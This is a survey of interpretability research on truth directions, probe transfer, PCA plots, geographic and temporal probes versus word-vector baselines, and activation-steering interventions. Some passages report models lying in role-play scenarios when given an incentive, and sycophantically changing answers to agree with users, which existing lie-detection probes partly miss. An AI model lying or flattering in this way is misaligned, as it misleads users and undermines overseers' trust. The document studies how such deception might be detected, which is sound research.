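The truth-and-polarity classifier did no better than logistic regression on new topics in familiar sentence forms. It did much better on the role-play replies, but that test covers only 104 clear-cut replies, such as an estate agent's answer to a buyer who asks about pests. The model mostly lied when the scenario gave it a reason to and was honest otherwise, so a probe could partly have detected the incentive rather than the lie. Six honest replies came from scenarios with an incentive to lie. The classifier got 82% of these right, averaged over repeated training runs, but six replies are too few to rule out that it was partly detecting the incentive.

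Some of the remaining errors come from the classifier's threshold rather than its direction. In the city data, the classifier mislabelled about 200 statements, all of them false. The true and false statements still separated perfectly along $t_G$, but the threshold had been learned on other topics and was in the wrong place. A plot of these activations would show two clean clusters, even though the classifier performed badly on them.

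Number comparisons gave very different pictures in the Llama-2 models, but they are easy to classify in Llama-3-8B. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate along the general direction and not along the polarity-sensitive one. The classifier, trained without any number comparisons, labelled 98% and 99% of them correctly, respectively.

### How averaging brings labels into PCA

Bürger and colleagues found evidence that truth takes up two dimensions, partly by running PCA on the average activations for true statements and for false statements in each centred dataset.

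Each centred dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, so its two averages are $m$ and $-m$. The line between them is the dataset's mass-mean direction. Averaging reduces several hundred statements to two points, grouped only by their truth labels. PCA on these points measures how many dimensions the mass-mean directions of the different datasets span. It can't measure how prominent truth is in the activations, because averaging has removed nearly all the other variation.

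The first two components explain over 60% of the variance in the averages, but this figure also needs a comparison with chance. Shuffling the labels before averaging would still give two mirror-image points for every dataset. The points would lie closer to the centre, but the share of variance would not reflect this because it is a proportion. Chance differences are also largest along the directions in which activations vary most, so a few components could explain much of the variance in the shuffled averages too. The success of $t_G$ on topics not used to fit it is therefore stronger evidence.

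### The flip depends on the layer

Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, because true and false statements separated most there. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of the similar Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share was falling.

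By the earlier formula, these shares correspond to an angle between the two lines of separation of about 126 degrees at layer 7 and 90 degrees at layer 12. Probe results are consistent with these angles. A probe trained on affirmative city statements classified held-out ones almost perfectly from layer 4, but its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. In the middle layers it began to work on negated statements too, although its training data contained none.

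Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth in language models. Marks and Tegmark's layer-by-layer plots of city statements and their negations show a similar sequence, though they used a different method and an older model from the same family. A plot that clearly separates true from false city statements in an early layer can therefore show a direction that reverses when the statements are negated.

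*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* looks for a dominant direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations without using truth labels. It takes pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracts one activation from the other, and finds the dominant direction of these differences. The calculation doesn't depend on which sentence in a pair is true. When the pairs included both affirmative and negated sentences, the dominant direction was almost identical to the polarity-sensitive one (cosine similarity 0.96) and only weakly similar to the general one (0.16).

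In the same model, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones. An unsupervised method had therefore picked out a direction that reverses on negated statements, rather than one that works for both kinds, because the reversing direction was more prominent. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the polarity results come from a single small model, so they would be weak evidence on their own. However, they agree with Poulis and colleagues' findings in the early layers of a model five times the size.

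### Truth directions that a plot would miss

Long and colleagues blamed varied wording for the failure of PCA to separate open-domain claims in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their results suggest that PCA also failed because the model often doesn't know whether a claim is true. The model correctly labelled about 97% of the curated affirmative statements as true or false, but only about 75% of the statements adapted from model editing and 76% of the claims written by GPT-3. Even a plot that perfectly displayed the model's judgements would therefore have about a quarter of the dots for either of these last two sets in the wrong colour.

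Poulis and colleagues measured the share of variance along the truth direction for nine kinds of statement. Six are about the locations of cities (F0 to F5) and three are arithmetic (A1 to A3). The figures are for layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column gives the largest share along any direction perpendicular to the truth direction.

| Task | What the statement involves | Truth direction | Largest other direction |
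|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | One city and its country | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| F1 | The same with "not" | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| F2 | Two city statements joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| F3 | How many of two cities are in a country | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| F4 | How many of five cities are in a country | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| F5 | Counts for two countries among six cities | 1.1% | 34.8% |
| A1 | One operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% | 32.6% |
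| A2 | Two operations | 0.7% | 36.0% |
| A3 | Three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

For the simple city statements, truth is one of the main sources of variation, so a PCA plot should show it. For arithmetic, some other direction has at least 32 times as much variance as the truth direction, and a plot of the top two components would probably not separate true statements from false ones. The exact figures depend on the method, because the truth direction here comes from logistic regression, which can give a different direction from the one along which truth shifts the activations.

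The A1 row shows how misleading such a plot could be. A probe trained only on sums with one operation, along a direction with 1% of the variance, separated true from false in the three simplest city tasks with an average AUROC of 0.96. The arithmetic data therefore contain a direction that also works for geography, although a PCA plot would probably not show it. Its 1% share of the variance is about 40 times the average for a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, which is 0.024%.

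An unclear plot and a failure to transfer can each occur without the other. In Llama-2-13B, the plot of "larger than" statements is clear, but its axis points the wrong way for "smaller than" statements. One-step arithmetic would probably have an unclear plot, but its truth direction transfers well.

On harder tasks, both problems appear together. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, although a probe trained on F4 reached 0.82. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country, much as in F2, but with more cities it has to count. Poulis and colleagues tried lists of intermediate length and found that most of the drop occurred between two cities and three. They suggest that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model recalls facts, and fail when it has to compute and store intermediate results. The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and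 colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length.

The wording around a statement also affects the probes. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it made the probes for the three simplest city tasks almost perpendicular to those trained on the bare statements. But with this wording, the direction from one-step arithmetic transferred perfectly to these tasks, with an AUROC of 1.0, and the direction from two-step arithmetic improved to 0.96. A truth axis in a plot of bare statements may therefore differ from the truth axis when someone asks the model a question.

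### Nearly perpendicular probes

Azizian and colleagues reached the most negative conclusion about a general truth direction. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, and used another language model to judge each answer. For each dataset, they trained a logistic-regression probe to predict from Qwen's activations whether an answer was correct. Probes for similar datasets, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions, worked on each other's data. Most other combinations did much worse, and most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

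They also trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, where it failed as well. Every weighted sum of the probes trained separately on those six datasets also failed. A probe trained on all seven datasets together performed nearly as well as the separate probes. They conclude that each task has its own "geometry of truth".

These probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct, whereas the ones above classify given statements as true or false. Unlike the truth of a statement, the correctness of an answer depends on whether the model has learned the fact and how hard the question is. A probe could predict correct arithmetic answers by detecting easy problems, and there is no reason that should help it predict correct answers in biology. The results are therefore more relevant to detecting a model's mistakes than to interpreting the axis in a plot of true and false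 statements.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It compares, in five models, the correctness directions from questions about science, biology and common misconceptions. The cosine similarities between these directions are at most 0.31, and most are below 0.17.

Low cosine similarity between two probes doesn't establish that truth has a different direction in each dataset. In the earlier 45-degree example, if a second dataset had an interfering feature on the other side of the truth axis, its logistic regression probe would turn 45 degrees the other way. The two probes would then be perpendicular, even though truth shifts the activations in the same direction in both datasets.

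Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, raise another objection. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions in their data. Two probes can differ greatly along all the others without this affecting how they classify anything. They therefore weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

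$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^T\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^T\Sigma w_A}\sqrt{w_B^T\Sigma w_B}}.$$

For example, suppose two probes both have a weight of 1 on a coordinate with variance 1. Each probe also has weights on other coordinates with variance 0.001. These weights are unrelated between the two probes, and their squares add up to 9 in each probe. The probes' ordinary cosine similarity is 0.1, but their variance-weighted cosine similarity is 0.99, so they would give almost the same scores.

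The weighted cosine similarity predicted how well probes transferred between datasets with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The high value is not very surprising, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores closely follow those of a probe that works on a dataset will also work on that dataset. But the comparison shows that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two probes agree.

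### Shared directions and sums of separate ones

Ying and colleagues also tested transfer directly, in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote true and false statements of four kinds (definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds) and took a fifth set, about ethical behaviour, from an existing dataset. A probe trained on any one of the five sets transferred well to the others. This is good evidence that statements given to the model share a direction, and it covers a wider range of topics than the earlier work.

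The probes failed on two other datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Ying and colleagues call this sycophantic lying. In the other, the prompt asks for statements by a dishonest person, and a true statement counts as the lie because it violates the user's expectation. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues infer that general truth directions exist, but that training on a single dataset fails to find them.

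A probe can transfer poorly between domains even when they share a truth direction. Suppose activations have three coordinates, and the first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in every domain. In domain A, the second coordinate is +3 for true and −3 for false, while the third is ±3 for reasons unrelated to truth. In domain B, the second and third coordinates swap roles. The mass-mean directions are then proportional to (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.1. The probe from A classifies B no better than chance, because the unrelated second coordinate contributes ±9 to its score and the first coordinate only ±1. Yet the first coordinate alone classifies both domains perfectly.

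But a probe that works on every dataset it was trained on doesn't have to use a shared direction. Suppose truth in domain A lies along one axis and truth in domain B along another, and neither domain varies along the other's axis. The sum of the two axes would then classify both domains perfectly, although they share no truth direction. Azizian and colleagues' results fit this account, since adding their seven separate probes worked about as well as training on all seven datasets at once.

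Testing on a domain left out of training can distinguish a shared direction from a sum of separate axes, since the sum would not work on the new domain. Such tests give good evidence of a shared direction for plain statements of fact. Bürger and colleagues' direction works on new topics, and each of Ying and colleagues' probes works on four kinds of statement not included in its training. The evidence for a shared direction is poor when the tests concern the correctness of a model's own answers.

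The joint probe doesn't settle the question for the two kinds of lying. It can't rely on factual truth alone, because a true statement counts as honest in most of the datasets but as a lie in the one with the dishonest speaker. It must also use something that changes with the instruction, much as $t_P$ changes with the word "not".

Ying and colleagues also looked for several general directions in the same activations. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were perpendicular by construction, and each classified statements in every domain with high accuracy. After removing four such directions, they could still find others that worked in a single domain and were close to chance elsewhere. The axis in a plot of true and false statements is therefore only one of many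 that separate the two classes.

Further training can also change how well a direction transfers. Probes trained on plain statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama's 8B and 70B models. In the chat versions, which are trained further to act as assistants, the AUROC was 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.62 for the 70B model.

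## Space and time: what word statistics alone recover

Marcus objected that simple word counts already contain a rough geography. One way to test this is to fit the same kind of probe to vectors built from word counts and compare the resulting map with the one from Llama-2. Ruder recommended baselines from older models for this reason, and added that spatial information did not seem to appear only in large models. Static word embeddings are a suitable baseline because they contain only information about which words occur together.

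### Maps from newspapers and word vectors

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to place 50 large US cities using only newspaper text. They took samples of three to five million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, and counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph. They compressed these counts with latent semantic analysis, which gave every word a vector of 300 numbers, and measured the similarity between each pair of city names. They then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities on a plane so that those with similar vectors lay close together.

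This procedure did not use the cities' coordinates, yet for all three newspapers one axis correlated with longitude and the other with latitude. The match was loose. Over both axes together, the correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*, so even the *Wall Street Journal* result accounted for only about 28% of the variation in position. Louwerse and Zwaan got a similar result from direct counts of which city names occur together. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (2020) reports that standard models of word statistics could not reproduce maps from texts without such co-occurrence.

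Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, point out that maps of this kind had no fixed orientation. The text did not distinguish latitude from longitude or north from south. A probe learns the orientation from its labels, which is one reason its map looks much more finished.

The closest precursor of the coloured PCA plots is *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013). It trained a vector for each word to predict the words around it, and plotted the vectors for countries and their capitals on two principal components. The training gave the model no information about what a capital is. In vectors of this type, the difference between a capital and its country is roughly the same for each pair, so "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lands nearest to "Paris". A model therefore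 doesn't need to process context to produce an orderly PCA plot of facts about the world.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared word vectors with early language models on 3,527 cities. They trained linear probes to predict the cities' coordinates and compared each probe's average error with that of the same probe trained on shuffled coordinates. The error was 50% lower for static Word2Vec vectors, 36% lower for GPT-2, 45% lower for the smaller version of BERT and 56% lower for the larger one. With a nonlinear probe, Word2Vec did better than all the language models. Typical errors were 2,500 to 5,000 km, small enough to place a city on the right continent but not much more precisely.

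### The same probe on averaged word vectors

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the comparison on two of Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets, world places and historical figures. He kept their train-test split and ridge regression, but replaced the activation for each name with the average of its words' static vectors. He also ran the probe on Llama-2-7B and on Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model trained on less text. The table gives $R^2$ for each representation on the same held-out items.

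| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec word vectors | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

A third set of word vectors, fastText, did better than the other two, scoring about 0.59 on coordinates and 0.57 on year of death. Over all held-out items, the Llama-2-7B probes scored 0.87 and 0.78. Gurnee and Tegmark published 0.88 and 0.79, so the original result reproduces.

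Averaged word vectors recover half the variance, which is a lot, but the errors are still large. GloVe's root-mean-square error is about 70% of the spread in the coordinates, twice that of Llama-2-7B.

Most of the gap must come from what Llama's layers do with a name, because neither the activations' extra dimensions nor simply combining the tokens of a split name explains much of it. When Barenholtz reduced the activations to their top 300 principal components, the same number of dimensions as a word vector, Llama's scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. When he averaged Llama's input vectors over all the tokens of a name, the probe scored 0.52 to 0.60, close to the static embeddings.

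To see what a probe could pick up from GloVe, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names changes with longitude or latitude. The vectors for eastern place names are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those for western place names are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Southern place names are closer to "dengue" and "madagascar". Similarity to a single word correlates with a coordinate at up to 0.45. A weighted sum of many such associations can produce a rough map, although no single word specifies a place's position.

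No small group of words accounts for the map, though. Removing the directions spanned by 68 country names lowered GloVe's $R^2$ for latitude by 0.095, about three times the drop from matched random words, but left most of the score intact. In an earlier version of the paper, the same removal lowered it by 0.41. That version used only 100 major cities, for which static vectors scored between 0.66 and 0.87 on coordinates. These scores are probably higher because major cities appear often in text and are hard to confuse with anything else.

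### Smaller and larger language models

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) used the same world dataset to probe many other models, including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and BERT. Even very small models gave recognisable maps, and $R^2$ rose steadily with size in every family, with no threshold at which a map suddenly appeared. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times its size.

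Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more weights to fit. Godey and colleagues checked for this by joining each activation to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. But a linear probe can't make any prediction from two copies that it couldn't make from one, so this control is weak evidence about the effect of adding new dimensions. Barenholtz's reduction to 300 components is a better check because it limits what the probe can fit.

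Godey and colleagues found that errors fell on every continent as the Pythia models grew, but became more unequal across countries, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Errors therefore fell proportionally more where they were already small. They also tended to be smaller for places whose country's name was common in the training text, while a place's population made no difference. These patterns fit both accounts of the map, since more text about a country would improve both word associations and an internal map.

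In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) built a time axis without training a probe. They used commercial embedding models, which return one vector per text, and subtracted the vectors of a few late texts from those of a few early ones. Apart from scale, this is the mass-mean calculation from the truth experiments. They report that it recovers a meaningful order in US presidential speeches and daily news, and that it also works for places. With so few labelled examples, the labels could supply little of the timeline. However, a speech contains the vocabulary of its year, so static word vectors might also put the speeches in order.

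### How good a map country names would give

Gurnee and Tegmark worried that a probe could produce their map using only country membership. To measure how well such a map would score, Barenholtz predicted each held-out place's position as the average position of the training places in its true country, without using any activations. This country-mean oracle has an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark got from Llama-2-70B. A plot of its predictions would show the continents in the right places and the colours in the right order, with all the towns of each country at a single point.

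Barenholtz measured how well the predictions order places within a country. The method subtracts each country's mean from both the predictions and the true values, then correlates what remains. For latitude, the correlation was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. Within continents, the correlations were 0.80, 0.64 and 0.33, so the representations differed more. Much of Llama's advantage over word vectors therefore comes from putting places in the right country.

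For historical figures, the equivalent oracle uses the century of death and has an $R^2$ of 1.00 after rounding. This is almost inevitable, because dates spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29 years, while the whole dataset has one of roughly 450. No representation ordered figures well within centuries, and the correlation for Llama-2-7B was only 0.12.

Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage is mostly coarse sorting into countries and centuries. But weak order within groups could also come from a continuous map with a lot of noise. Suppose that the activations held each item's true value plus random error unrelated to that value. If $w$ is the share of the variance that lies within groups, a probe with a score of $R^2$ would then order items within groups with a correlation of

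$$r = \sqrt{\frac{w}{w + 1/R^2 - 1}}.$$

The within-group share is about 0.04 for latitude and 0.004 for year of death. The next table compares the correlations from this formula with the ones Barenholtz measured.

| Representation | Latitude within countries: formula | Measured | Year within centuries: formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
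| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

For dates, the measured values are almost exactly what a noisy timeline would give, so the weak order within centuries is not evidence that the models have only century labels. This match is not evidence for a single time axis either, because GloVe's values also fit a noisy timeline, and its order presumably comes from vocabulary that changes gradually from one era to the next.

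For places, every representation falls short of the formula. The predictions follow country boundaries more than a uniformly noisy map would, which supports Barenholtz's reading of the world map.

He also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country. This raised Llama's $R^2$ from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, even though it removed all differences between predictions within a country. But averaging would also improve a noisy continuous map, which is why Gurnee and Tegmark's median markers for US states look more accurate than the individual dots. This result therefore supports his reading less strongly than the comparison in the table does.

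### Vectors for entities instead of words

An averaged word vector can't distinguish places or people that share a name. In "Dallas County, Iowa", the vector for "Dallas" mostly reflects text about the city in Texas. A language model can use the rest of the name to identify the right Dallas, which could explain part of its advantage.

Barenholtz therefore repeated the test with Wikipedia2Vec, which has static vectors for Wikipedia entities as well as for words. The entity vector for a town reflects only associations with that town. The following scores cover the held-out items that have an entity vector.

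| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | Order within countries, latitude | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 | 0.74 | 124 |
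| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors predicted year of death better than Pythia did, and Barenholtz could not distinguish their $R^2$ from Llama's. Fixed associations are therefore enough to produce most of the timeline's accuracy once someone has identified the person.

The result for places is less one-sided than the $R^2$ values alone suggest. Entity vectors match Pythia on $R^2$, but their median error is twice as large. $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions can lower it sharply. Pythia probably places most towns fairly accurately but gets some completely wrong, perhaps because they share a name with another place, while the entity vectors rarely make such mistakes but are less precise overall. Llama-2-7B's median error is 758 km, less than a third of the entity vectors' 2,448 km, so its map contains much more detail, although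 both maps are recognisable.

The entity vectors also have two advantages over a language model. Each vector is already matched to a specific entity, whereas Llama has to infer the entity from its name. And the vectors come from Wikipedia, the source of both datasets. Barenholtz therefore calls them an existence proof and not a fair competitor. They show that word associations can support accurate decoding, but not that Llama relies on the same associations.

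The items with an entity vector, 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, are also easier to predict than the rest. On places without one, Llama's $R^2$ falls from about 0.90 to 0.70, and GloVe's from about 0.5 to 0.3. The drop is similar for all the representations Barenholtz compared on both groups, so leaving out the items without a vector doesn't distort the comparison much. It does make the scores in the table higher than they would be for the full datasets.

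### Leaving out continents and long periods

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could place a missing country in roughly the right direction, since its neighbours were still in the training data. For historical figures, leaving out a century raised the proximity error only from 0.129 to 0.133 with Llama-2-7B. A missing century has centuries on both sides, and the median error is close to 100 years anyway, so training without it makes little difference.

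Barenholtz left out much larger blocks, training each probe on four continents and testing it on the fifth, and repeated this for every continent. All the representations failed this test. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both on random splits. The entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68.

The average that sets the zero point of $R^2$ includes places on the missing continent, which were not in the probe's training data. A fairer baseline for these negative scores is to always guess the average of the four training continents. If the average longitudes are roughly 85°W for the Americas, 13°E for Europe, 18°E for Africa, 85°E for Asia and 145°E for Oceania, this guess would give an $R^2$ between −0.6 and −0.7 for longitude. It would also put American places about 140 degrees too far east, close to the median errors of 142 to 153 degrees that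 Barenholtz found for them. The activations therefore hardly helped the probes predict longitude.

If the probe had found a longitude direction that works the same way everywhere, it should have placed American towns to the west of Europe. The test is therefore strong evidence that the published map doesn't display such a direction, but one with low variance could still exist in the activations and contribute little to the probe. Ridge regression favours features with large variance, and with thousands of weights, it can fit the training places using features specific to each country or continent, which don't help it locate places in a new one.

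Predictions of dates generalised slightly better. Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and left each out of training in turn. The $R^2$ was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B, 0.11 for Pythia, and below 0 for all the word vectors and entity vectors. This is one of the few tests in which the language models retain some accuracy and every static baseline fails, although 0.19 is far below the 0.78 from a random split. When the first or last period is left out, the probe also has to predict dates outside the range it was trained on. Llama's median error was 509 years when Barenholtz left out everyone who died before 1151.

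### Removing the country from the activations

To measure how much the language models and the word vectors share, Barenholtz predicted each activation from the static vector for the same name, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on the remainder. The subtraction removed a third or less of the variance in the activations but most of the geographic information. Llama's $R^2$ on the two coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. When he repeated the procedure with static vectors assigned to the wrong names, the scores barely changed from their values before subtraction.

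This overlap could be entirely country membership, since both kinds of vector contain it. Barenholtz therefore also removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from country labels. Probes trained on what remained had an $R^2$ of 0.01 or less, but they still ordered places within their countries, with correlations in Llama-2-7B of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

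The two results are compatible because so little of the variance lies within countries. If 4% of the variance in latitude is within countries and the correlation there is 0.55, the probe can explain at most $0.04 \times 0.55^2$, or about 1%, of the total. A probe can therefore capture a fair amount of local geography even when its $R^2$ is near zero.

Removing the country features also improves the order within countries, where the correlation for latitude had been 0.35. A likely reason is that the original probe mostly learned to separate countries. If the activation for a Brazilian town resembled those for Portuguese towns, the probe would move it towards Portugal, regardless of where it lies within Brazil. Without the country features, such errors disappear and the probe can fit the smaller differences. The activations therefore contain more local geography than the published map shows.

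Static word vectors also contain part of this local geography. When Barenholtz also removed the part of the activations that these vectors could predict beyond country membership, Llama's correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing random directions with the same variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52. For historical figures, the equivalent step lowered the weak order within centuries from 0.13 to 0.03, so almost none of it was specific to the language model.

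More than two-thirds of the within-country correlation for places therefore remains after the removal of both country labels and word vectors. This is the best evidence in the comparison that Llama-2-7B encodes more geography than word associations supply. But the removal used vectors for the words in a name, not the stronger entity vectors, which order places within countries fairly well on their own and might account for some of the remaining correlation.

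Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding and generalisation to held-out entities can't establish that a language model has a world model, though he doesn't claim that language models lack one. He suggests testing items whose location or date differs from what their names and usual associations imply, and running the baseline on larger models, since Llama-2-7B was the largest he tried. Gurnee and Tegmark's US dataset would be another useful test, because country membership can't help the probe there. A probe on Llama-2-7B reaches an $R^2$ of 0.80 on that dataset, and a probe on static vectors would show how much of that score requires a language model.

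## Interventions: whether the plotted directions change the output

Several researchers tested whether language models use the directions in these plots by changing activations while a model was running. They shifted the activations for false statements towards those for true ones, moved the activations for cities to different positions on the map, held single neurons at fixed values, and replaced the activation for a number with a point on a fitted curve. Each time, they checked whether the output changed as expected from the plot.

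### Turning false statements into true ones

Marks and Tegmark gave the Llama-2 models a prompt with two Spanish–English translations, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third without a label. For the next word, they recorded the model's probability of TRUE minus its probability of FALSE. $PD^-$ is the average of this difference over false statements, and $PD^+$ is the average over true ones.

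They then added a probe's direction $\theta$ to the middle-layer activations at the end of each false statement and measured the average again, which gives $PD^-_*$. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the original gap that this change closes:

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}.$$

An NIE of 0 means the edit had no effect. An NIE of 1 means the edit made the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The opposite edit subtracts $\theta$ from the activations of true statements, and its NIE swaps the roles of the two averages.

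Suppose, using made-up probabilities, that the average is −0.6 for false statements and +0.7 for true ones, a gap of 1.3. If adding $\theta$ raises the average for false statements to +0.4, the NIE is 1.0/1.3, or 0.77. With an NIE of 0.13, that average would rise only to −0.43, so the model would still usually answer FALSE.

The next table gives the NIEs for several directions, all tested on translations, which none of the probes had seen in training.

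| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
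| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction from city statements changes the output several times as much as the logistic regression direction does, although the two probes classify the translations about equally well. A direction can therefore separate true statements from false ones well but have little effect on the model's answer.

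Part of the difference probably comes from the length of the vector added. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raises the probe's score for the average false training statement to its score for the average true one. For the mass-mean probe, this vector is the whole difference between the two averages, while for logistic regression it is only the part of that difference that lies along the probe's weights. If the two directions are 45 degrees apart, the logistic regression vector is 71% as long as the mass-mean vector, and at 80 degrees it is 17% as long. Testing both at the same length would show how much of the mass-mean probe's advantage comes from its direction. In the 70B model, however, the two probes trained on cities have similar effects.

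The control with likely text casts doubt on the claim that these edits change the model's representation of truth. Its mass-mean direction comes from passages with no truth value, which end in either a likely or an unlikely token. In the 13B model, this direction has almost the same effect on false statements as the direction from "larger than" statements (0.70 and 0.71). Its effect is also at least as large as that of the direction from both kinds of number comparison. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because true translations also tend to be probable text. They leave open why the direction works so well when the corresponding probe classifies true and false statements poorly.

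A high NIE on translations therefore can't distinguish a truth direction from a direction for plausible text. Negated translations would be a better test, because the true ones tend to be less probable than the false ones. Adding a truth direction should still push the answer towards TRUE, while adding a direction for plausibility or close association might do nothing or push it towards FALSE.

Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data sharply reduced the effect in the 13B model, although it made the probe more accurate on translations. Under the earlier equation with a truth vector $f$ and a reversing vector $g$, mixing the two datasets leaves $f$ in the mass-mean direction and cancels $g$. If $f$ had produced the whole effect, the NIEs would have stayed the same, so much of the effect of the "larger than" direction in this model seems to come from something other than truth.

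In the 70B model, the same mixing makes almost no difference, and adding negations to the city statements increases the effect in both models. These results fit a real truth direction better, because the effect remains when features that reverse between the datasets cancel out.

Marks and Tegmark report no test with random vectors of the same length. Some probes had only weak effects in the 13B model, which shows that not every intervention changes the answer, but those vectors may also have been shorter.

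### Moving cities on the map

Marcus's criticism that the world map showed only a correlation prompted a direct test on smaller models. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities from the activations of GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion), then used the probes to edit those activations.

Let $L$ be the error between the probe's prediction and the city's true coordinates. Each step of the edit changes the activation $h$ in the direction that reduces this error fastest:

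$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}.$$

After enough steps, the probe predicts the city's true location from the edited activation. Reversing the sign of the steps moves the prediction away from that location.

One experiment used a separate classifier, trained to predict a city's country from the model's last layer. Editing an earlier layer towards the city's true location made the classifier more accurate, editing away from it made the classifier less accurate, and adding random noise made no difference. An edit that moved Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered them for Japan and China, but not by enough to change its answer.

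The noise control shows that an arbitrary disturbance doesn't improve the classifier. But the edit uses the city's true coordinates, which strongly hint at the answer. If the later layers just pass this information along, a classifier trained on the last layer can pick it up even if GPT-Neo never uses it to choose a word.

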